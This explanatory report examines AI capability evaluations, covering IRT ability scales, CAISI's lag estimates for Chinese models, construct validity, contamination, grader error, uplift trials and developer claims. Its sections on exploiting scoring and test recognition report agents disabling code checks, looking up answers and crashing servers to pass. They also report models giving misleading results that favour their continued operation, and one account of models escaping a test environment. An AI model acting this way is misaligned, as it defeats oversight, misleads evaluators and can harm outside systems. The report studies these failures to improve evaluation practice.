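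p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When a model of ability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ, its odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). It therefore succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

CAISI reports ability in points, as in the Elo ratings of chess players, and 400 points multiply the odds by 10. In the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated these abilities, with 95% confidence intervals:

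| Model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. The effect on the chance of success depends on the task:

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
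| 90% | 99% |

V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is 54 points, so the data do not clearly separate the two models.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. CAISI used 16 benchmarks for the V4 Pro estimates in May 2026 and 15 for the GLM-5.2 estimates in July, and it fits overall and cyber abilities separately. Readers therefore can't compare V4 Pro's estimate of 800 with a number from a later chart unless CAISI has put both on a common scale.

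The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, not to odds calculated from a whole benchmark's score. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and V4 Pro scored 44%, which gives an odds ratio of only 4.5. IRT can explain the smaller ratio. Suppose V4 Pro solves half of a benchmark's tasks 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, for an average of 50%. According to the table above, GPT-5.5 would average about 80%. The odds ratio for the whole benchmark would then be about 4, even though it is 14 on every task.

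IRT explains the variation between benchmarks less well. The ratio is 5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond but 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.3 on FrontierScience. Different mixes of easy and hard tasks could cause part of that variation. The ratio would also vary if V4 Pro were further behind in some skills than in others.

### What the scale assumes

CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability, so a model that is better at hacking should also be better at mathematics. V4 Pro doesn't fit this well. It is 199 points behind Opus 4.6 in estimated ability, yet it scored slightly higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks. It scored 14 to 17 points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Chance could account for some of V4 Pro's small leads, but the pattern suggests that the two models have different strengths, which a single ability score averages.

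*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) tested the assumption on a public ranking run by Hugging Face and found that most of the ranking's benchmarks measure a similar property. The main exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models resist common biases. This finding gives some support for combining tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the ranking included nothing like CAISI's long hacking and programming tasks.

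*Beyond Scores* (2026) is less favourable. It compares methods that use a model's results on one benchmark to predict which questions it will get right on another. A method that estimates many narrow abilities had average scores between 0.77 and 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. IRT with a single ability scored 0.5. But without data on the new questions' difficulty, single-ability IRT has to give them all the same chance of success, and any method that does this scores exactly 0.5. CAISI can estimate the difficulty of its tasks because it has results on them from many models. The finding is a reason not to use CAISI's points to predict which new tasks a model will solve, but it doesn't show that CAISI's ranking is wrong.

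The formula has other simplifications:

- It assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. More complex versions of IRT drop this assumption. CAISI says it chose the simple version because it is simple and predicts well, though neither report gives figures for its predictions.
- It assumes that a weak enough model almost always fails. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets 25%.
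- It treats each result as right or wrong. PortBench awards partial scores for the share of hidden test cases a program passes, and CAISI doesn't explain how it fits those in.

The estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. For the V4 Pro estimates, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning benchmark in the results table, so it seems to have carried a fifth of the total weight, as much as all the mathematics tests together. Equal weighting is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the data. A buyer who wants a model for programming would choose different weights and might get a different ranking.

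IRT also lets CAISI estimate a score when a model hasn't attempted every task, which is how it imputed V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking puzzles. CAISI estimates the difficulty of the missing puzzles from other models' results, and V4 Pro's ability from its own results. The formula then gives V4 Pro's chance of solving each puzzle it didn't attempt, and adding up the chances gives an expected score for the full set. This is better than using the percentage of attempted puzzles it solved, because those puzzles may have been easier or harder than the rest.

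Imputation works only if V4 Pro's strengths on the missing puzzles resemble those on the puzzles it attempted. CAISI doesn't state how many puzzles V4 Pro attempted. It also gives no margin of error for the 32%, although the other scores in that row of the GLM-5.2 report all have standard errors. The margin for the 32% should be wider than theirs, since CAISI derived it from fewer attempts.

Kimi K3's overall cyber score is a more extreme case because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Its confidence interval is wider to account for the smaller number of tasks. But if Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking browser software, the estimate will be too high or too low, and the interval doesn't account for that error.

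### How points become months

The simplest way to estimate a lag like V4 Pro's eight months is to find an older American model with similar ability and count the months between the two releases. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI also compares trends by fitting a straight line through each country's frontier models, which it defines as models that score higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which CAISI also puts at roughly eight months. In the GLM-5.2 report, it starts the lines with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that could reason at length before answering.

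The shaded bands show which straight lines are compatible with the data at the 95% level, but not whether progress follows a straight line or will continue. The definition of a frontier model may also push the lines up slightly, because a model is more likely to count as a record if luck raised its score.

If GPT-5's ability was also about 800 points, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight months before GPT-5.5, or about 57 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of ±28 points makes the eight-month estimate uncertain by only about half a month either way. The choice of benchmarks can easily change the estimate by more than that.

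The American models that CAISI matched with GLM-5.2 were six months older for overall capabilities (GPT-5.2) and four months older for cyber (Opus 4.6). The overall lag had been eight months for V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. Readers can't tell from the two reports how much of the change in the lag comes from the better model and how much from the different tests.

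A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. At 57 points a month, a gap of 460 points is a lag of eight months. If the American companies had been improving twice as fast, the same gap would be a lag of four months, although V4 Pro would be no more likely to solve any task. The lag does not predict how long a Chinese developer will need to catch up, because that depends on what both sides do next.

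### Disagreement over the eight months

Other comparisons give different answers for the same model:

| Evidence on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparison | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | About as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI's short cyber tasks | Comparable to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
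| CAISI's five domains | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI defends its figure over the one implied by DeepSeek's results partly by citing the precautions it took in testing. It fixed its benchmarks in advance, included two that are not public, and gave every model the same agent and budget. It also found that V4 Pro did worse on several reasoning and agent benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report.

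The main weakness of CAISI's figure is that the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 comes largely from three of the nine benchmarks in its table, and each has a complication. V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles is imputed. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI averaged the ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the benchmark's official method. None of this suggests that the three scores are wrong, and one would expect a gap to appear on hard tests, since a mathematics test where both models score 96% leaves almost no room for one. Still, an estimate that depends so much on three tests is less certain than its margin of half a month suggests.

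UK AISI's figures do not contradict CAISI's, because they concern only cyber capabilities. AISI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, although in this case the models are the same. AISI estimated that the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. It warned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

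Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October.

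A small percentage gap and a lag of eight months can both be true. CAISI's own results for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro show how:

| Benchmarks averaged | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 86.6% | 72.1% | 17% |
| Without the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 4% |

The shortfall here is the difference between the two models' average scores, as a percentage of GPT-5.5's average. Leaving out the three hardest tests for V4 Pro cuts it from 17% to 4%. Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as models approach full marks, because the leader has less room to improve. Single figures such as "eight months" and "4%" leave out how much the gap varied by type of task. The best summary of CAISI's evidence is that V4 Pro was well behind on hacking, rewriting software and abstract puzzles, and nearly level on science and mathematics questions.

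### Two scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4 ± 0.9 in CAISI's own report to 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment, or 24.4% according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The agencies didn't explain the change, but it may be due to how the benchmark works.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes a ladder of 16 capability flags for each of the 41 software flaws. A model earns the lowest flags by reaching the faulty code and the highest by running its own code on the target. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures. If all 16 flags count for every flaw, there are 656 in total, and the difference between 21.4% and 24.4% is about half a flag per flaw.

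The difference could be due to chance. The published margin of ± 0.9 matches what the standard error formula gives for 1,968 independent results (656 flags over three runs). If CAISI calculated it that way, the margin is probably too small, because the flags are not independent. A model usually has to earn the lower flags before it can reach the higher ones, so one good idea can earn several at once. If the published margin is correct and the newer score has a similar one, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40, or about one time in four if the true standard errors were twice as large.

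The agencies may also have combined the runs differently. In their headline results, Lee and Brumley count a flag if the model captured it in any of three runs, and they also report the average of the three. The choice can change the score a lot. A flag that a model captures half the time adds 50% of a flag to the average, on expectation, but has an 88% chance of being counted under the best-of-three rule. The 21.4% looks like an average, since no whole number of flags out of 656 rounds to it. The 24.4% could be 160 flags out of 656, from a single run or a best-of-three count, but this is weak evidence because about two thirds of all percentages with one decimal place match some whole number of flags.

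Coaching is a third candidate. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran ExploitBench with a feature called AutoNudge switched on, but the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't mention the setting. AutoNudge is probably the coaching that Lee and Brumley describe, in which the software prompts a model that has gone 50 turns without submitting anything, is running low on turns or has stopped early. In their tests, GPT-5.5 built at least one basic attack tool for 22 flaws with coaching, up from 13 without it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors. GLM 5.1, an earlier model from Z.ai, stayed at three. Changing this setting could therefore alter both the scores and the ranking, and the standard error would not reflect the effect.

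The top scores also changed. Mythos Preview had the highest score in the GLM-5.2 report, at 57.2%, but according to The Decoder, the leading American models in the Kimi K3 assessment averaged 76.2%. The text of the assessment doesn't name those models. If they included Mythos Preview, CAISI probably changed something that affects every model, but if they were all newer, the increase may simply be progress.

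The reason for the two GLM-5.2 scores therefore remains unknown. Publishing the number of runs, the rule for combining them and the coaching setting would probably explain the difference. Without those details, a three-point gap between models scored in different reports is too small to show which model is better at building attacks.

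## Whether a test supports the claim made from it

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people use it to measure. Running a test more times doesn't improve its construct validity, and standard errors don't reflect it. If CAISI ran ExploitBench so many times that chance no longer affected the score, it would know exactly how well a model attacks the benchmark's 41 browser flaws. It still wouldn't know how well the model attacks a bank or a power station, unless those attacks need the same skills.

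Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, offers three questions for checking a claim about a model: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and does the evidence connect the two? The same score can support one claim but not another. If a model does arithmetic correctly, people can use it as a calculator, but that is little reason to call it intelligent.

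The guide's main example is GPQA. A model that scores 90% can usually pick the right answer to hard multiple-choice science questions. People often claim from such a score that the model can reason about science, but it could get the same score by remembering similar questions or ruling out wrong options. A tester could look for better evidence by changing the details of each problem or removing the options. Stanford HAI regards GPQA as a rigorous benchmark and blames the unsupported claims on how people interpret and market the results. NIST makes the same complaint about claims of "mathematical reasoning" that rest on accuracy in maths problems.

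Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several kinds of evidence that can connect a test to a claim, which they take from psychological testing. Applied to government tests, four of them look like this:

- **Content.** The tasks should cover all the important parts of the ability. ExploitBench covers attacks on one component of one browser, which is a narrow basis for a claim about hacking in general.
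- **Prediction.** Scores should predict how models perform later, in real settings.
- **Agreement with similar tests.** CAISI and UK AISI used different tasks and both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.
- **Disagreement with unrelated tests.** If a hacking benchmark ranked models exactly as a history quiz does, it might not be measuring hacking skill in particular.

Bean and colleagues also checked how often benchmark creators provide such evidence. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Just over half (53%) of those 445 papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world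 tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

About 12% of the benchmarks in the review took all their tasks from easily obtained datasets, which can skew a test in ways that are hard to notice. AIME, the mathematics competition that CAISI uses, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. The review predates ExploitBench and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its percentages describe academic practice up to 2024, not the quality of CAISI's tests.

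### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model has access to a benchmark's tasks or answers before or during the test. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, including benchmark questions and discussions of them. The model may then score well from memory. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse when researchers tested them on new problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. A benchmark can also lose value without any leak, because developers who keep trying to raise their scores will adopt whatever techniques happen to suit it.

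An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during a test. The testing company Scale AI caught models doing this, according to NIST. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks the tester keeps private. A public benchmark can include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it, but only if they search for the string. Testers can also write new questions for each round or block the relevant websites.

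Comparing public and private benchmark scores can suggest contamination but rarely confirms or rules it out. GLM-5.2 is much further behind Mythos Preview on PortBench, which is private, than on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. GLM-5.2's training data might have included material from the public benchmark, but PortBench might instead require skills that the model lacks.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right. Halving the error rate from 40% to 20% raises a model's score by 20 points, but halving it from 4% to 2% raises it by only two. Chance or mistakes in the test can easily hide a difference that small. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 97%. GPQA Diamond is close to saturated for the five models that CAISI compared. A saturated test can still identify a weak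 model or show that a tester has installed a strong one correctly.

When models score near the maximum on standard tests, the remedy is to use harder tasks, but changing the tasks makes new models difficult to compare with old ones. It can also weaken construct validity, because evaluators are turning to broader abilities, such as working as an agent, which combine many skills and are harder to define than school mathematics.

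### Agents that exploit the scoring

Some agents pass a test without doing what the tester intended. CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, and NIST published the results in December 2025. CAISI counts it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester has set it up.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs in which cheating produced a pass (minimum) |
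|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Looked up or installed a newer version of the program | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacking known flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

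CAISI presents these rates as lower bounds, so the true rates may be higher. A cheating rate of 4.8% matters when two models are a few points apart. It wouldn't explain the 14-point lead that Kimi K2 Thinking had over DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench unless Kimi K2 Thinking cheated much more often than average, which can't be checked from the table because it doesn't break the rates down by model.

This definition of cheating depends on the tester's intention, not the model's. An agent that looks up an answer has cheated in this sense even if nobody told it not to. Crashing a server is a real form of attack, so the CVE-Bench passes show an ability, but not the one CAISI wanted to measure. A model that sticks to the intended task can also score lower than one that doesn't.

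Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more directly, by building versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. These rates are much higher than CAISI's, partly because the models had no honest way to pass. The trend is more worrying than the rates, because if stronger models cheat more, benchmark scores will overstate their lead over weaker ones.

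CAISI recommends reading records of what agents did, closing loopholes and stating the rules in the prompt. It also wants each benchmark to have standard rules about which tools an agent may use. Restricting an agent's access can also protect outsiders. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* cites reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face.

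### Graders that make mistakes

Most benchmarks mark answers automatically. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording or format. About 17% used a language model as a judge, which can mark thousands of free-form answers but can misread them.

The effect on scores is easy to calculate. If a model succeeds on a share p of tasks, and the grader wrongly fails a share a of the correct answers and wrongly passes a share b of the incorrect ones, then

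measured score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of incorrect ones. A model that solves 90% of the tasks will score 86%, and one that solves 40% will score 41%. The measured gap is 45 points instead of 50, mostly because the grading errors lower the stronger model's score.

The review gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Bean and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to screen papers and compared its decisions with human ones on a sample of 50. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses relevant papers or picks irrelevant ones, was 84%. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, so a current one would probably do better. But the human experts also disagreed. When two reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testers should therefore check an automatic grader against people's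 marks and also report how often the people agree.

### What a low score shows

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without Z.ai's recommended prompt. A poor prompt can leave unclear what kind of answer the tester wants, and a small budget can stop the model before it finishes.

The remedy is to try several prompts, tools and budgets before the main test. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes these elicitation experiments as a step in an evaluation. Testers should run them on separate practice tasks, because choosing the prompt that does best on the real tasks would inflate the score. They also need to put similar effort into each model they compare. Even then, they can never be sure that no better prompt exists,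 so showing that a model can't do something takes much more evidence than showing that it can.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Tests often differ from ordinary use in ways a model could notice, such as overly tidy files or a contrived situation. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation.

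The possibility that a model recognised a test mainly weakens reassuring results. If a model builds a working attack during a test, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, it may be unable to do so or may have performed below its ability. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, but neither step rules out recognition.

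### NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests

In January 2026 CAISI released a draft guide for evaluators, NIST AI 800-2. As NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains, its practices follow the three stages of an evaluation:

1. **Define.** Evaluators set out what they want to learn and choose benchmarks to suit. This is the stage at which they can make sure that the test fits the claim.
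2. **Run.** They implement the evaluation and carry it out. The International Network's document divides similar work into designing the protocol, writing the code, running the test while tracking the results, and debugging.
3. **Report.** They analyse the results and publish them. Good reporting would have let readers work out why GLM-5.2 got two different scores on ExploitBench.

The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at companies and testing organisations. It covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST considers most useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation goal.

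The guide still appears to be a draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and in July the International Network's document still linked to the first version. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's updates did not include a final version.

Scholars at Princeton University submitted one of the comments. They had studied the reliability of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They describe their findings as preliminary but consistent with field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their results in real use. Unreliability could explain part of such a gap. An agent that completes each task nine times out of ten will finish a job of ten consecutive tasks only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), assuming failures are independent and nobody corrects them.

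### From a simulated network to a real one

"The Last Ones", the simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI use, is closer to real hacking than a set of puzzles because an agent has to connect 32 steps into one attack. But it is still easier than many real targets. UK AISI and CAISI point out that it has no defensive software or active defenders, and that its builders deliberately included an attack path. A real network may have no path that the model can find.

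A success on the network therefore supports some claims and not others:

| Claim | Does a success support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can carry out a long attack without human help | Yes, for an attack of this kind |
| It can attack a small, weakly defended company network | Yes, according to the agencies, if someone directs it and gives it initial access |
| It can break into a company from outside | No, because the test starts inside the network |
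| It can avoid detection | No, because setting off alarms costs it nothing |
| It can defeat a well-defended company | No, because nobody is defending the network |
| Criminals are using it in this way | No, because that requires evidence from outside the test |

The result also doesn't show that the model would fail against a better-defended network. The test doesn't penalize noisy activity, so it can't distinguish a model that is unable to hide from one that didn't try, though a test with active defenders could. Failure is ambiguous too, because each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens and a model that runs out might have succeeded with more.

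### What people can do with a model's help

For some risks, most clearly biological ones, the important question is how much a model helps a person. Models have outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory methods, but someone who wants to make a virus also needs practical skill. An uplift study measures the help directly by comparing people who have access to a model with similar people who don't.

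*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models or only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who judged their results didn't know who was in which group.

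The main measure was how many participants completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

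The difference on the main measure was far from statistically significant. The cell-growing result narrowly missed significance for the full groups and reached it among the people who attended nearly every session. The second result is weaker evidence because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of many comparisons the researchers made. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when its members didn't finish.

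The trial does not show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing all three tasks. Pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with no benefit or a modest one, but probably not with a very large one.

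Elicitation was a problem here too, but in this study the participants had to do it themselves. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner might not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. An expert might have got more out of the same models, but participants who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

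The results also apply only to the models of the time. At the start, participants could use Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks and Opus 4.1 for the last few days. By December 2026 most of these models were more than 17 months old. CAISI has since judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5. The trial is therefore poor evidence about what a novice could do with the best current models, and the paper warns against using it to estimate the worst case. The trial also left out parts of the real process, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be harder than the tasks it tested.

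NIST AI 800-2 doesn't cover experiments of this kind. CAISSI's draft guide to them is NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) presented it for public comment on 24 November, so the draft's practices may change.

The result of an uplift study depends partly on the comparison group. A model would look more useful next to people with only a textbook than next to people with the internet, who already have a lot of help. Researchers also need to know in advance how often people succeed without AI, because they can learn little about a model's benefit from a task that almost everyone fails. In the biology trial, pilot tests had made the tasks look easier than they were, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more time for participants to finish. The delay before publication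 is harder to fix. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then the developers had released newer models.

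## Claims made by developers

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro contains the model's scores on 22 tests. According to CAISI, those scores imply that the model is about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI's own tests imply a lag of about eight months. All the scores could be accurate despite this difference.

### How the choice of tests changes the result

Only two benchmarks appear in both reports. DeepSeek (2026) and CAISI give these scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, in per cent:

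| Benchmark | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | V4 Pro (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 (DeepSeek) | Opus 4.6 (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 90 | 91.3 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 80.6 | 74 | 80.8 | 79 |

The scores on GPQA Diamond are almost identical. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI's score is about seven points lower for V4 Pro and two points lower for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek ran V4 Pro with software it had written and allowed up to 500 steps per task, which may have suited the model better than CAISI's standard agent and token budget. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since CAISI's standard error for V4 Pro was 2.8 points.

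The choice of tests matters more. V4 Pro averages one point higher than Opus 4.6 on the 20 tests for which DeepSeek gives percentage scores for both models, but five points lower on CAISI's nine benchmarks. V4 Pro's largest leads on DeepSeek's list are in olympiad-style mathematics (89.8% against 75.3%) and short factual questions (57.9% against 46.2%). The list contains no hacking or abstract puzzles, and CAISI found large gaps on both.

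A developer could produce such a result on purpose without inventing a single score. Suppose a model trails a rival by five points on average, but the gap varies between tests with a standard deviation of nine points, about as much as in CAISI's results. If the developer runs many tests and publishes only the better half, the average published difference will be

−5 + 0.8 × 9 ≈ +2 points

and the weaker model will appear to lead. (The 0.8 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the upper half of a normal distribution and its mean.)

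There is no evidence that DeepSeek chose benchmarks to favor V4 Pro. It gives scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 tests, and V4 Pro trails on 13 of them. DeepSeek also couldn't have run PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. A list of popular benchmarks may still overstate a model's ability unintentionally, because developers know these benchmarks and try to do well on them.

One CAISI chart shows benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags the American models, and a companion chart shows benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek, on which V4 Pro is roughly level with them. Both charts are selective, but CAISI says it fixed its overall list in advance, and it prints all nine results in a table, so readers can see what its chart leaves out. They can't check DeepSeek's selection in the same way without knowing whether it ran other tests and left them out.

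### DeepSeek's own estimate was less flattering

CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores. Based on its reasoning benchmarks, DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro trailed the leading models by about three to six months. On agentic tasks, it said that V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in internal tests and approached Opus 4.5, which was about five months old. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree less than the figures of two and eight months suggest.

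The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cited DeepSeek's three-to-six-month estimate and called it broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. But it applied the estimate to V4 Pro as a whole, when DeepSeek had been referring only to reasoning. It also described V4 Pro as comparable to GPT-5.2, although DeepSeek claimed better reasoning scores for V4 Pro. Official assessors can avoid such slips by stating a claim's scope when they quote it.

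A company's admission that its product is behind competitors deserves more weight than a boast, because the company has no obvious reason to invent it, but it may still be inaccurate. DeepSeek's internal comparison of V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 included a coding test of 30 tasks, which the company selected from about 200 that its engineers supplied. V4 Pro passed 67% and Opus 4.5 passed 70%, a difference of one task.

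### What an assessor can do with a claim

An assessor can treat a developer's claim in at least five ways, and CAISI used all of them in its report on GLM-5.2:

| Treatment | What CAISI did | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quote and attribute | Printed Z.ai's placing of GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, in quotation marks and with a footnote | It remains a developer claim |
| Comment | Agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for "coding", and defined the word to include cyber tasks | Readers learn CAISI's opinion and how it understands the claim |
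| Contradict | Reported that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench | Readers can weigh the claim against a tested result |
| Reproduce | Reran two tests and matched Z.ai's scores | Those two scores become tested results |
| Record that there is none | Stated that Z.ai had published no results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards | Readers know that CAISI hasn't left anything out |

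CAISI's results are strong evidence against Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was "roughly" between the two Claude models "under similar token consumption", but they don't quite settle the matter. CAISI used a different test with its own token limit, and its results table has no score for Opus 4.7. A direct check would run Z.ai's coding benchmarks on all three models and compare them at equal token use.

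Reproduction strengthens the evidence only for the scores that the assessor reran. CAISI reran two benchmarks, mainly to check its installation and not because those scores were the most important claims. Saying that "CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results" would be misleading without naming the two benchmarks, neither of which measures coding.

### The STREAM standard

To judge a score that nobody has reproduced, readers need to know how the developer obtained it. Developers usually explain this in a model report, also known as a model card or system card, which they publish with a new model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for these reports, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and has 28 criteria in six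 categories:

| Category | Examples of what a model report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What danger the test relates to, and which results would show that the model has or lacks the capability |
| Test construction and scoring | How many questions there are, and who or what marks the answers |
| Elicitation | Which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, prompts and tools |
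| Performance | The average or best score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How well human experts did, or why the developer made no such comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a poor test described in full could get a higher grade than an excellent test described incompletely. STREAM lets developers leave out details that might help people make weapons if they show those details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party.

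Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three developer reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them graded the report independently for most of the tests, and the group then discussed the grades and sent them to the companies for comment. They counted a criterion as partially met if the report gave minimal information about it, and fully met if it gave most of what they considered ideal.

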